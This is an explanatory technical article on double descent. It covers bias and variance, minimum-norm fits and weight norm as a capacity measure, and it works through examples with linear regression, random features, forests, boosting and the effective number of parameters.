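# Double descent and the U-shaped curve of test loss against weight norm

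## Test loss, model capacity and weight norm

Double descent is a pattern in machine learning in which a model's error on new data falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as one quantity, most often the number of parameters, increases. It attracted attention because the standard account in statistics allows only one fall and one rise, which form a U-shaped curve. When some of the same results are plotted against the size of the trained weights instead of their number, the curve looks much like a U again.

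### Training loss, test loss and the U-curve

Supervised learning starts from n training examples, each an input x with a label y. A training procedure adjusts the parameters of a model f, also called its weights, to make the average error on those examples small. With squared error this average, the training loss, is

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))².

Test loss is the same kind of average over examples not used in training, and it is the loss that matters when the model is in use. A model underfits when its training loss is high, and its test loss is then usually high too. It overfits when its training loss is low but its test loss is high. Papers also call test loss "risk" or "generalisation error", and classification experiments often report test error, the share of new examples that the model gets wrong.

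The lecture notes for CS229, Stanford's machine-learning course, give a standard example in which the true relation is quadratic and the labels contain some random noise. A straight line would fit badly even with unlimited data, because the true relation is not linear. A fifth-degree polynomial passes through every training point but predicts new points poorly. It gives three quite different curves when fitted to three different samples from the same source. It would come close to the true quadratic on a very large sample, so its poor predictions are due to the small sample size.

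Bias and variance put numbers on these two kinds of failure. Imagine drawing many training sets, fitting the model to each, and averaging the predictions at some input x. Bias is the gap between that average prediction and the truth; variance is how far the individual predictions scatter around their average. For squared error the expected test loss splits exactly:

expected test loss = σ² + bias² + variance,

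where σ² is the noise in the labels, which no model can predict. "Excess" test loss leaves σ² out. For classification there is no agreed equivalent of this formula, according to the same notes.

The textbook U-curve rests on the claim that as a model's capacity (the range of patterns it can fit) grows, its bias shrinks and its variance grows. Their sum falls while bias shrinks faster than variance grows, reaches a minimum, and rises once variance grows faster. The practical advice was to choose a capacity near that minimum. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) quotes a widely used textbook: "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

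The bias-variance decomposition is an algebraic identity, but the claim that variance must keep growing with model capacity is empirical and could be wrong. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) measured bias and variance in neural networks of increasing width and found that both decreased. Neal also re-examined the 1992 paper by Geman and co-authors that had made the trade-off famous for neural networks, and argued that its experiments never gave strong evidence of a trade-off in the number of parameters.

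### Fitting the training data exactly

A three-point example introduces most of the remaining terms. Suppose the true relation is y = x, the training points are at x = −1, 0 and 1, and noise raises the middle label from 0 to 0.3. The best-fitting straight line is y = 0.1 + x. It misses every training point slightly and is 0.1 above the true line everywhere.

A quadratic has three parameters, one for each point, and exactly one quadratic passes through all three points: y = 0.3 + x − 0.3x². Its training loss is zero, but the one wrong label bends the whole curve because no other quadratic fits. At x = 2, the quadratic predicts 1.1, while the true value is 2 and the line predicts 2.1.

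The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model and its training procedure can just fit every training example. In plain linear regression, this happens when the number of parameters equals the number of examples. For neural networks, the parameter count alone doesn't determine the threshold, because the same network may fit the data after long training but not after short training. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) therefore define the capacity of a whole training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error.

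Now allow a cubic. With four parameters and three points the model is overparameterised: it has more parameters than an exact fit needs. The expression x³ − x is zero at all three training inputs, so any multiple of it can go in without disturbing the fit, and every curve of the form

y = 0.3 + (1 − c)x − 0.3x² + cx³

has zero training loss. The data cannot choose between them. A common way to choose is by weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights (the L2 norm). Here the squared norm is 0.18 + (1 − c)² + c². It equals 41.18 at c = 5 and 1.18 at c = 0, and it is lowest, at 0.68, when c = ½. That last cubic is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest weight norm. It has a special place in the theory because, in linear models, gradient descent started from zero weights arrives at it without any instruction to keep the weights small.

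Preferring the fit with the smallest norm can be the wrong choice. In this example, the minimum-norm cubic is slightly worse than the quadratic. Between −1 and 1, the mean squared distance from the truth is 0.067 for the cubic, 0.048 for the quadratic and 0.01 for the line. Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, simulate a larger regression in which test loss goes through a double descent, but the best model does not fit the training data exactly. In their simulation, the strongest part of the true signal lay in directions along which the inputs varied little.

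A ridge penalty expresses the same preference for small weights by degrees. Training then minimises

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖ is the weight norm and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the straight line above, the solution has intercept 0.3/(3 + λ) and slope 2/(2 + λ). With λ = 0 these are 0.1 and 1; with λ = 2 they shrink to 0.06 and 0.5. The larger penalty makes the line less sensitive to the noisy label and also drags its slope away from the correct value, so variance falls and bias rises. As λ shrinks towards zero in an overparameterised linear model, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution. In neural networks the usual form is weight decay, so named because each training step first multiplies all the weights by a number just below one.

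The misplaced middle label is an example of label noise. Real datasets contain some label noise, and experimenters often add more on purpose. Nakkiran and colleagues give each training example a random incorrect label with a fixed probability. They choose these labels once, before training. They found that every form of double descent was strongest with such noise, though in several realistic cases a peak appeared without it.

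### Double descent along four axes

Double descent is best known as a function of the number of parameters. With the training set fixed, test loss falls as the model grows, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. Test loss can also be plotted against the number of training examples. A fixed model may then get worse over some range as data are added, with the peak where it can only just fit them all. Over training time, the test loss of one large network falls, rises around the time the network comes to fit its training set, and falls again if training continues. The same pattern can appear as the regularisation strength λ is reduced and nothing else changes.

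Nakkiran and colleagues offer an intuition for the peak that matches the three-point example. At the threshold, effectively only one model fits the data, and forcing it to fit even slightly wrong labels destroys its overall shape. Past the threshold, many models fit, and training can find one that fits the noise with less damage to its shape. They present this explanation as informal for deep networks and supported by formal theory only for linear models.

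Each of these curves varies one quantity and holds the others fixed, so a statement about double descent means little unless it specifies which one varies. Nakkiran and colleagues plot test error against both network width and training time. Their plot contains a curve in width for each training time and a curve in training time for each width, so every trained network lies on one of each. The fixed quantities also affect where the peak falls. A larger training set is harder to fit, which moves the peak towards larger models, so a model well past the peak on a small dataset may be at the peak on a larger one.

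Tuning λ separately at each point, rather than holding it fixed, can hide double descent. The Stanford CS229 notes show a linear model whose test error peaks sharply as training examples are added, but the peak largely disappears when λ is tuned for each sample size. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that common regularising practices may be why double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale.

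### Early observations and the name

The peak was observed well before the term "double descent" existed. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to 1989, when Vallet and co-authors trained linear classifiers by minimum-norm regression on artificial data and saw test error descend twice as the number of examples grew. In 1990 Opper and co-authors gave a first theoretical result. They proved, for particular settings in the limit of very large models, that the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as the ratio of examples to parameters moves away from 1 in either direction. In 2000 Duin published curves for real data, plotted against the number of features, that look much like the later, well-known double descent curves.

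The linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, showed no peak in Duin's experiments. Theory from the 1990s also predicted no peak for a closely related method. So the peak depended on the fitting method as well as the number of parameters.

Belkin and colleagues named double descent and made it widely known in 2019. They drew a single curve, with the textbook U to the left of the interpolation threshold and a second descent to the right, and showed it in random-feature models, small neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. They also suggested that the effect may have been historically overlooked, which prompted Loog and colleagues to write a letter in response. In it, Loog and colleagues acknowledged that the 2019 results go significantly beyond the linear case. Later in 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues showed that the pattern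 also occurs in modern deep networks and as training time increases.

Double descent took so long to catch on largely because classical statisticians mostly worked with a small, fixed set of features and nearly always regularised the richer models they did use, which flattens the peak in test loss. Dar and colleagues add that nobody had a good explanation of the whole curve, even for linear regression, until 2019.

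### Weight norm as a rival measure of capacity

All of this uses the number of parameters as the measure of capacity, a habit with theory behind it. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1988) derived bounds on how many training examples a network needs before its performance on new examples can be trusted. In these bounds, the required number of examples grows at least as fast as the number of weights. Yet in practice, networks often did well with far fewer examples than weights.

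Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, proposed an answer that the paper's subtitle sums up: "the size of the weights is more important than the size of the network". The result concerns networks of sigmoid units, whose output flattens out for large inputs. Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, an earlier conference version, supposes that the absolute values of the weights at each unit add up to no more than A. The gap between the true error rate and an estimate made from the training data then shrinks at a rate of about

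(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) · √(log n / m),

where m is the number of training examples, n here is the number of inputs, ℓ is the number of layers and c is a constant. The number of units appears nowhere. A network can be as wide as one likes, and the guarantee holds so long as the weights stay small. Part of the reason is that a sigmoid unit with small weights works in the nearly straight middle of its range, so that the whole network behaves much like a linear model.

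The bound is a weak predictor of test error. With three layers and A = 10, its first factor is a million, ignoring c. Because the bound is an upper limit on error, it cannot by itself imply that test loss is a U-shaped function of the norm. It also uses the sum of the absolute values of each unit's weights, while most later work uses the L2 norm of all the weights. The lasting idea is that a model with a great many small weights can be a simple function.

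A model's weight norm can fall as its parameter count rises. The model y = 2x has one weight and a norm of 2. Replacing the input with a hundred copies of itself, each with weight 0.02, leaves the function unchanged and multiplies the parameter count by 100, but reduces the norm to 0.2. Belkin and colleagues give a less artificial example, in which they fit ten data points with random features. With 40 features, the fitted curve is jagged and its norm, rescaled for the number of features, is about 695. With 4,000 features, the curve is visibly smoother and the norm is about 159.

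Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, later reached a similar idea through experiments on network size. They trained networks with one hidden layer on two standard image datasets, without explicit regularisation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough to bring training error to zero, but test error kept falling as they added more. They also found no significant overfitting in a smaller version of the experiment with random labels on five percent of the examples. They concluded that something other than size was limiting these networks, and conjectured that training favours solutions with small norm. However, they wrote that they did not know what the hidden measure of complexity was, and their experiments varied width rather than norm.

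Weight norm is also an imperfect measure of capacity. The hundred copies above changed the norm without changing the function. In a network of rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs through and output zero otherwise, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it can also change the norm without changing the network's output. In *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) credit Bartlett with pioneering the use of norm to measure capacity, but say they do not claim that the L2 norm is the best measure.

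An experimenter picks the number of parameters before training, whereas the weight norm is usually a result of training and need not rise steadily as the model grows. The Stanford CS229 notes include a linear case in which double descent disappears when the same test errors are plotted against the norm. How can test loss descend twice as model size increases but form a U when plotted against weight norm?

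## Linear regression as the number of examples grows

Linear regression on random inputs is the simplest case with a formula for the whole test-loss curve, including its peak. Each input x has d independent features, each with variance 1. The label is y = x·β plus noise with variance σ², where β is the vector of true weights. Training gives the ordinary least-squares fit when the number of examples n exceeds d, and the minimum-norm solution when d exceeds n. For these features, the excess test loss of a fitted weight vector w is its squared distance from β, ‖w − β‖².

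Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the value this loss approaches as n and d grow large in a fixed ratio:

excess test loss = σ²d/(n − d) when n > d,

excess test loss = ‖β‖²(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n) when d > n.

The n > d formula was an older result. Hastie and colleagues mainly studied the effect of adding features to a fixed dataset. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, held d fixed and let n grow.

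The term ‖β‖²(1 − n/d) is bias. With fewer examples than features, the training inputs span only n of the d directions in input space, and the minimum-norm solution has zero weight in the others. On average, n random directions out of d capture a fraction n/d of ‖β‖², and the fit misses the rest. When n exceeds d, the bias is zero. The terms containing σ² are variance.

This split treats the training inputs as given and averages only over the noise. Averaging over fresh draws of the training inputs as well, as in the earlier definition of bias, turns part of the bias into variance, which is why Nakkiran's bias term is (1 − n/d)²‖β‖². Under both conventions, the total is the same and its divergence at n = d comes from the noise term.

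### An example with 500 features

Take d = 500, ‖β‖² = 10 and σ² = 1.

| Examples n | Bias | Variance | Excess test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 250 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 342 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 5.32 |
| 450 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 495 | 0.1 | 99 | 99.1 |
| 550 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding data increases the test loss between about 342 and 500 examples. Predicting zero every time gives a loss of 10, and the fitted model does worse than that between 450 and 550 examples. The loss is 5.32 at 342 examples and doesn't return to that level until about 594.

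The loss stops falling when one more example raises the variance as much as it lowers the bias. Each new example lowers the bias by ‖β‖²/d, which is 0.02 here, and raises the variance by about σ²d/(d − n)², which is 0.008 at n = 250, 0.02 at n = 342 and 0.2 at n = 450. In general, the turning point is at n = d(1 − σ/‖β‖), so cleaner labels shorten the range over which more examples raise the loss but do not eliminate it. Nakkiran simulated a problem with much cleaner labels, with d = 1000, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1, for which the formula gives a turning point of 900 examples. The average over 50 trials closely followed the theory. If σ is as large as ‖β‖, the loss rises from the first example until n = d.

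The formulas are least accurate at the peak. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives an exact version for Gaussian features and any n and d, which amounts to subtracting 1 from the denominators d − n and n − d. This raises the loss from 10 to 10.2 at n = 450, but from 99.1 to 123.9 at n = 495. At 499, 500 and 501 examples the expected loss is infinite. Any single training set still gives a finite loss, but extremely bad fits are common enough to make the average diverge.

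### Why the noise is amplified near n = d

Suppose a regression has two features and true weights (1, 1). With no data, the fitted weights are (0, 0) and the excess loss is 2.

1. The first example has input (1, 0) and the correct label, 1. The minimum-norm fit is (1, 0), and the loss falls to 1.
2. The second has input (1, 0.1). Its label should be 1.1, but noise raises it to 1.4. There is now exactly one perfect fit. The first weight must be 1, so the second must be (1.4 − 1)/0.1 = 4, and the loss jumps to 9.
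3. The third has input (0, 1) and the correct label, 1. No weights fit all three examples, and least squares settles on about (1.15, 1.01), with a loss of 0.02.

The error at the second step is large because the two inputs differ by only 0.1 in the second feature. Fitting both labels means dividing the difference between them by 0.1, so an error of 0.3 in a label becomes an error of 3 in a weight.

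Singular values measure the same thing in any number of dimensions. Write the training inputs as the rows of an n × d data matrix X. Its singular value decomposition gives a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in input space, each with a singular value sᵣ. The square of sᵣ is the sum of the squared components of the training inputs along vᵣ, so a small sᵣ means that the inputs barely vary in that direction. To find the weight along vᵣ, least squares divides a combination of the labels by sᵣ, and the noise in the labels is divided by sᵣ too. The variance of the whole fit is therefore

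σ² Σ 1/sᵣ²,

summed over the directions with nonzero sᵣ. A direction in which the inputs do not vary at all adds nothing to this sum, because the minimum-norm solution puts no weight there. The harm comes from directions in which they vary slightly. In the two-feature example, the smallest nonzero singular value is 1 after one example, 0.07 after two and 1 again after three.

*The smallest singular value of a random rectangular matrix* (2008) proves that the smallest singular value of a large random matrix is, with high probability, at least of the order √a − √(b − 1), where a is the longer side of the matrix and b the shorter. With 500 features, this expression is 6.6 at n = 250, 0.13 at n = 495, 0.02 at n = 500 and 9.3 at n = 1000.

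Nakkiran explains why the small values appear just before the threshold. A new example has a squared length of about d, but only about d − n of that lies outside the directions that earlier examples span. When d = 500, that is half of the squared length after 250 examples but only one per cent after 495, so the fit must determine the weight in a new direction from a very small part of the input. Once n passes d, there are no new directions left, and each further example adds some variation along all the existing ones, including the weakest. The weight norm of the fit also peaks at n = d, because the amplified noise ends up in the weights.

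### Three factors that must coincide

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, tested this mechanism on real data. They compare the fitted model's prediction at a test input x with that of the best possible linear model. The difference is

Σ (1/sᵣ)(x·vᵣ)(uᵣ·e),

plus a bias term when d exceeds n. Here e lists the errors that even the best linear model makes on the training examples, and uᵣ is the combination of training examples that goes with direction vᵣ. Each term is a product of three factors, so the loss explodes only if all three are unfavourable in the same direction: the training inputs vary a little along it, the test input has a large component along it, and the errors e line up with it.

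They ran ordinary linear regression on three easily available datasets (life expectancy from the World Health Organization, California house prices and the progression of diabetes) and on one synthetic dataset. As they increased the number of training examples, test loss spiked at n = d on all four. They then removed the factors one at a time:

- To remove the small singular values, they set every singular value below a cutoff to zero and tried a range of cutoffs. (A ridge penalty has a similar effect, and a well-tuned one removes the peak.)
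- To control the test inputs, they projected them onto the leading singular directions of the training inputs.
- To remove the errors e, they fitted a linear model to the entire dataset and replaced all the labels with its predictions, so that the true relationship was exactly linear.

The 2023 paper reports that each change prevented double descent. A later version, ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified*, qualifies this, reporting that the first two changes shrank or removed the spike and the third removed it. It also describes the reverse experiment, in which shifting the training errors towards the direction with the smallest singular value made test loss 10 to 1,000 times larger and left training loss unchanged.

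Since the equation is an algebraic identity, some of these results follow from it automatically. For example, if e is zero, the sum is zero. The experiments also show that the three factors occur together in ordinary datasets without anyone arranging it, and that the errors needn't be random noise. A missing feature has the same effect, as does a curved relationship that a straight line cannot fit. But this account explains only the spike, and a model well past it can still perform poorly. On the life-expectancy data, test loss stayed high when there were more features than examples, which the later version attributes to the bias term.

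In most experiments the smallest singular value is lowest when n equals d, so it is hard to say which of the two matters. *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (Klishin, Kutz and Manohar, 2026) has a case that separates them. It reconstructs maps of sea-surface temperature from a few sensors by treating each map as a weighted sum of 100 fixed patterns. The sensor readings correspond to examples and the 100 weights to parameters. With carefully placed sensors, the error spiked at about 100 sensors, to roughly ten times the normal variability of the data. With randomly placed sensors, it reached that level at the 24th sensor, which was in a spot where the patterns hardly vary and so introduced a tiny singular value. At 100 randomly placed sensors, the error was more than a hundred times the normal variability. This is good evidence that the error depends on the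 singular values rather than on n = d itself, which is where small ones are hardest to avoid.

The factor involving the test input may also help to explain why statisticians were slow to notice the peak. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, points out that much of classical statistics measured prediction error at the training inputs, with freshly drawn noise in the labels. That kind of error can have no second descent, because a model that fits the training data exactly predicts the old noisy label at each training input, so its excess loss there is σ² however many parameters it has. In the 500-feature example, this in-sample loss is 1 for every n up to 500 and then falls as 500/n, while the loss on new inputs rises above 99. Liao and Mahoney (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, plot both losses for a simulation with 512 features,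 and only the loss on new inputs has a peak. A training input's component along vᵣ is at most sᵣ, which cancels the division by sᵣ in the sum above, but a new input's component can be larger.

### Adding features instead of examples

The same formulas apply if n stays fixed and d grows, but the curve has a different shape, with a descent after the peak but none before it. With ‖β‖² = 10 and σ² = 1 as before, and n fixed at 500, the loss is 1 with 250 features, 9 with 450 and 99 with 495. Past the threshold it falls to 10.9 with 550 features and 5.32 with about 731, then rises slowly towards 10.

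The reason is that a least-squares fit with fewer features than examples has no bias in this setup, so extra features only add variance. The setup is also an odd way to represent a growing model. The d features carry all the signal whatever d is, even when d = 1, so each value of d is a different problem.

To get a first descent, some of the signal has to lie outside the included features. Hastie and colleagues analyse this case too. Let m be the part of ‖β‖² that belongs to features the model leaves out. The excess loss becomes

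m + (m + σ²)d/(n − d) when n > d,

m + (‖β‖² − m)(1 − n/d) + (m + σ²)n/(d − n) when d > n.

The omitted signal raises the test loss both because the model cannot predict it and because it acts as additional label noise during training. Adding features reduces m, which can reduce this error.

Suppose m = 10/(1 + d/n)², one of a family of rates that Hastie and colleagues consider. With n = 500 examples, the loss is 10 with no features, 8.87 with 125 features, 36.7 with 450 and 7.67 with 1,000. The loss shows a full double descent, and its second low point is below the first.

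Even with omitted signal, a first descent occurs only if the early features capture that signal quickly enough to outweigh the variance they add. When m shrinks as (1 + d/n)⁻ᵃ, the loss falls below its starting value before the peak only if a is greater than 1 + σ²/‖β‖², which is 1.1 in this example.

The order in which features enter can matter just as much. Belkin, Hsu and Xu take 40 examples and 100 features, with ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 1/25. If features enter in random order, the loss rises from the start, peaks around 40 features and then falls to its lowest point, 0.63, with all 100. If the most useful features enter first, with the squared weight of the jth proportional to 1/j², the paper's formula gives a loss that drops from 1 to about 0.08 with 14 features, then peaks and ends at the same 0.63. So the second descent can lead to the best model or to one with about eight times the loss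 of a small model with well-chosen features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu think random order is closer to much of machine learning, where features are plentiful and individually weak, and ordering by usefulness is closer to science, where people choose features with care.

The loss rises slowly back towards 10 at very large d only because the features are independent and have equal variance. Hastie and colleagues also study inputs in which every feature is a noisy measurement of the same 20 hidden variables, and the label depends on those variables. In this case, extra features help average out the measurement noise, and past the threshold the loss keeps falling no matter how many are added.

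## Random features, trees and boosting as parameters are added

Belkin and colleagues made double descent famous with experiments on MNIST and other standard datasets. In each experiment, they added parameters until the model fitted its training set exactly, and then kept adding them. Later papers dispute whether the models past the peak in test loss are more complex than those before it.

### The 2019 experiments

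A random Fourier feature converts an image x into one number, exp(i v·x), where v is a random vector drawn before training. The model predicts with a weighted sum of N such features, and training sets only the weights. Belkin and colleagues found these weights by least squares, taking the minimum-norm solution when N exceeded the number of examples n. With 10,000 MNIST images, test loss first traced a U and then peaked at N = 10,000, where the model could not classify new digits. With more features, the loss fell below the lowest point of the U. As N grows without limit, the model approaches a kernel machine, a classical method that they could fit directly and that did better than any finite N.

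The norm of the weights also peaked at N = 10,000 and fell from there on. The same two peaks appeared on subsets of four other datasets, covering photographs, house numbers, speech and text. The explanation Belkin and colleagues propose is that a larger set of features allows more exact fits, including some with a smaller norm, and that a small norm goes with a smooth function. They support it with a theorem for labels without noise. With high probability, the error of an exact fit h is everywhere below

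A exp(−B(n/log n)^(1/d)) · (‖h*‖ + ‖h‖),

where h* is the true function, d is the number of input dimensions, A and B are constants, and the norm measures how irregular a function is. A smaller norm gives a lower limit on the error. But for MNIST, with d = 784, the quantity (n/log n)^(1/d) only grows from about 1.002 to 1.009 as n goes from 10 to 10,000. The theorem gives a reason to prefer small norms and is far too loose to predict the size of the second descent.

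A decision tree sorts inputs into regions, called leaves, through a series of yes-or-no tests on single features, and predicts the average training label in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues, again using 10,000 MNIST images, first let a single tree grow to a limit of 2,000 leaves. They then kept that limit and averaged the predictions of more trees, up to 20. The trees differ because each split considers only a random subset of the features. Test loss peaked at the end of the first stage, with one large tree, and fell as they added more trees.

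Boosting trains small trees in sequence, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. Here the trees had at most 10 leaves and the learning rate was high, at 0.85, so that training error reached zero quickly. After that, averaging several separately boosted models increased the parameter count. The peak again came at the switch from adding trees to averaging models. Double descent was less apparent with a learning rate of 0.1.

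### An exact formula for random Fourier series

Random features on MNIST have no simple formula for the test loss, but a one-dimensional relative does. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, consider a signal built from D frequencies of equal average strength, with total energy 1. The learner observes it at about n of D possible positions, chosen at random, with noise of total energy σ². It then fits p randomly chosen frequencies by minimum-norm least squares. Write a = n/D, b = p/D and m for the smaller of the two. As D grows, the excess test loss approaches

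1 − 2m + (1 + σ²) m(1 − m)/|a − b|,

which is infinite at p = n.

With D = 1,000, n = 800 and no noise, the loss is 1 with no frequencies, 0.8 with 400, infinite with 800 and 0.2 with all 1,000. The peak appears even without label noise because the frequencies outside the model act as noise, like the omitted features in the previous section. With n = 400, the loss rises from the first frequency, peaks at 400 and then falls to 0.6. Xu and colleagues call this shape, which lacks the first descent, "degenerate" double descent. Without noise, it occurs whenever n is at most half of D.

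The overparameterised side always has the lower minimum when there is no noise, but the underparameterised side can have the lower one when the noise is strong. By the formula, the change occurs at σ = 1, where the noise and signal have equal energy. Above that, it is best to fit no frequencies.

### Leaves, rounds and ensembles

The tree experiments added parameters by increasing the number of leaves per tree up to the peak in test loss, and by adding more trees after it. The boosting experiments made the same kind of switch, with boosting rounds in place of leaves. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, reran both with the two stages separated. With the number of trees fixed, test loss was U-shaped or levelled off as the leaves per tree increased. With the number of leaves fixed, it fell and then levelled off as trees were added. Boosting showed the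 same pattern. The double descent came from joining a curve from the first stage to one from the second.

If that is right, an experimenter should be able to put the peak anywhere. When Curth and colleagues started adding trees earlier, while the first tree was still small, the peak moved to the new changeover point. It disappeared when they switched early enough. Some of these models had a second descent without ever reaching zero training error.

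Interpolation matters in the original experiment mainly because it forces the switch from adding leaves to adding trees. A tree cannot have more leaves than training examples, and it stops growing sooner if every leaf already contains only one label, but the number of trees has no such limit.

Others had already objected to the forest result. *To Bag is to Prune* (2020) compares adding trees to drawing a larger sample, in that the average converges by the law of large numbers and the model becomes no more complex. Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, make a similar argument using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. A known upper bound on test error depends on the average complexity of a forest's trees, so the total number of leaves is the wrong quantity to plot test error against.

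In an experiment on five datasets, the limit on leaves per tree was raised from 2 to 16,384. Test error for forests of 256 trees fell steadily on four of the datasets, and the forests overfit slightly on the fifth. Test error for single trees followed a U-shaped curve on four of the five.

However, Buschjäger and Morik's own measure, Rademacher complexity, does not explain why forests do so well. On four of the five datasets, the forests had a higher average Rademacher complexity than the single trees but lower test error. They conclude that the training algorithm matters more than the model's capacity.

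Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, ran two experiments that suggest what averaging contributes. In the first, they repeated the sequence of adding leaves and then trees on 10,000 MNIST images, using cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The loss peaked near the threshold and dropped as they added trees. In the second, they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random labels. The best possible prediction is then an equal probability for every class, which gives a loss of log 10, or about 2.30. Near the threshold, single networks had an average loss of 8.66, while a Bayesian ensemble, which averages the predictions of many plausible networks, stayed at about 2.30. This fits the view that much of the peak comes from relying on a single fitted model when many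 others would explain the data as well.

### Minimum-norm regression as a fit of fixed size

Random Fourier features are a harder case for this argument because the experimenter adds the same kind of feature throughout. Curth and colleagues argue that the change happens inside the fitting method.

Suppose the only training example has two features, x = (3, 4), and the label 10. The minimum-norm fit has weights (1.2, 1.6). We can get the same fit by using each input's coordinate along the direction of the training input, (0.6, 0.8), as its only feature. The training example has the coordinate 5, so the single weight must be 2. For a new input (1, 0), the first method predicts 1.2, and the second multiplies the coordinate 0.6 by 2 to get the same prediction. Adding a hundred more features would change the direction, but the second method would still fit only one weight.

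The general proposition covers any n examples with more than n features, provided that no example is a combination of the others. Minimum-norm regression then gives the same predictions as a procedure with two steps:

1. Find the n directions along which the training inputs vary, without looking at the labels.
2. Fit an ordinary regression with n weights to the inputs' coordinates along those directions.

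These directions are the principal components of the inputs, apart from a detail about centring the data. Statisticians have long used a related method, principal component regression, which keeps only the k components with the most variation. Minimum-norm regression keeps all of them. So past the threshold, the number of fitted weights stays at n, and adding features only changes the components.

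This gives two quantities to vary separately, the number of components k and the number of excess features (those beyond k). On MNIST, test loss was U-shaped in k when the number of excess features was fixed, and fell steadily with excess features when k was fixed. Curth and colleagues moved or removed the peak by holding k at a value below n and adding excess features from there. They also produced several peaks, including some at more than n features, by alternating between increasing k and adding excess features, while training error fell throughout.

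These experiments are strong evidence that the position of the peak depends on how parameters are added, but they do not show that the original peak at N = n is an artefact. In the forest experiment, the experimenters chose when to stop growing the tree and start averaging. In regression, the change occurs at N = n because n examples can determine at most n weights, so anyone who adds features and uses the minimum-norm solution will find it there. The exact formula for Fourier series also has its peak at N = n.

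The new description is also compatible with the singular-value account in the previous section. Curth and colleagues measured the singular values of the random features and found that adding features raised the smallest singular values most clearly. A "richer" set of components is therefore, at least in part, one that amplifies label errors less.

### The effective number of parameters

To compare such different models on one axis, Curth and colleagues turn to an older idea from statistics. Linear regression, trees, forests and boosted trees can all express a prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels,

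f(x) = Σ sᵢ(x) yᵢ.

A prediction that spreads its weight over many labels is smooth, and one that relies on a few labels is flexible. For a set of M inputs xⱼ, the effective number of parameters is

(n/M) Σⱼ Σᵢ sᵢ(xⱼ)².

The formula gives n/k for a model that averages the labels of the k nearest training examples. For ordinary linear regression with fewer features than examples, evaluated on the training inputs, it gives the number of features.

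The effective number depends on which inputs go into the formula. With 10,000 training examples and a tree with one example in each leaf, every prediction copies a single label, so the effective number is 10,000. If 20 such trees are averaged, they may copy 20 different labels at a new input, each with a weight of 1/20, which lowers the effective number to 500. At a training input, all 20 trees copy that input's own label, so the effective number remains 10,000. Older versions of the measure used only the training inputs, so they would give 10,000 for both the single tree and the average.

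In the MNIST experiments, the effective number of parameters measured on test inputs rose up to the changeover and never rose after it. When test loss was plotted against this number, the points from the second descent folded back over the first part of the curve, and the plot looked like a U for trees, boosting and random features.

The previous section's regression on n = 500 examples, where added features gradually captured more of the signal, illustrates the folding. With d features, its effective number of parameters on new inputs is nd/(n − d) below the threshold and n²/(d − n) above it.

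| Features d | Effective number | Excess test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 167 | 8.87 |
| 250 | 500 | 9.89 |
| 450 | 4,500 | 36.7 |
| 550 | 5,000 | 35.7 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 7.67 |
| 2,000 | 167 | 8.07 |

With no features, the effective number is 0 and the loss is 10, and both return to those values as d grows without limit. The models below the threshold therefore lie on one U, and those above it lie on a second, lower U. At an effective number of 500, the loss is 9.89 on the first and 7.67 on the second. Plotting loss against the effective number thus removes the second descent, but the effective number alone does not determine the loss. Curth and colleagues saw something similar on MNIST, where more trees or more excess features shifted the whole curve down and to the left and made its rise less steep.

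In the table, a model with 450 weights has an effective number of parameters of 4,500, nine times the number of training examples. In this setting the effective number equals n/σ² times the variance, so the horizontal axis already measures the variance, which is one of the two parts of the excess loss.

### A measure that keeps the second descent

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, make this their main objection. They prove that if the labels are pure noise with variance σ², independent of the inputs, the expected test loss is

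σ²(1 + p/n),

where p is the effective number on test inputs. In their view such a measure rules out double descent by construction. That goes too far, because real labels also carry a signal, and the fit can miss part of it. In the table, two models with the same effective number have different losses. But the core of the objection is sound: a peak caused by high variance will always end up at the far right of an axis that measures variance.

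Their alternative ignores the fitted weights and looks only at the features. For two random inputs, it takes the angle between their feature vectors and computes

complexity = 1 − average of cos²(angle).

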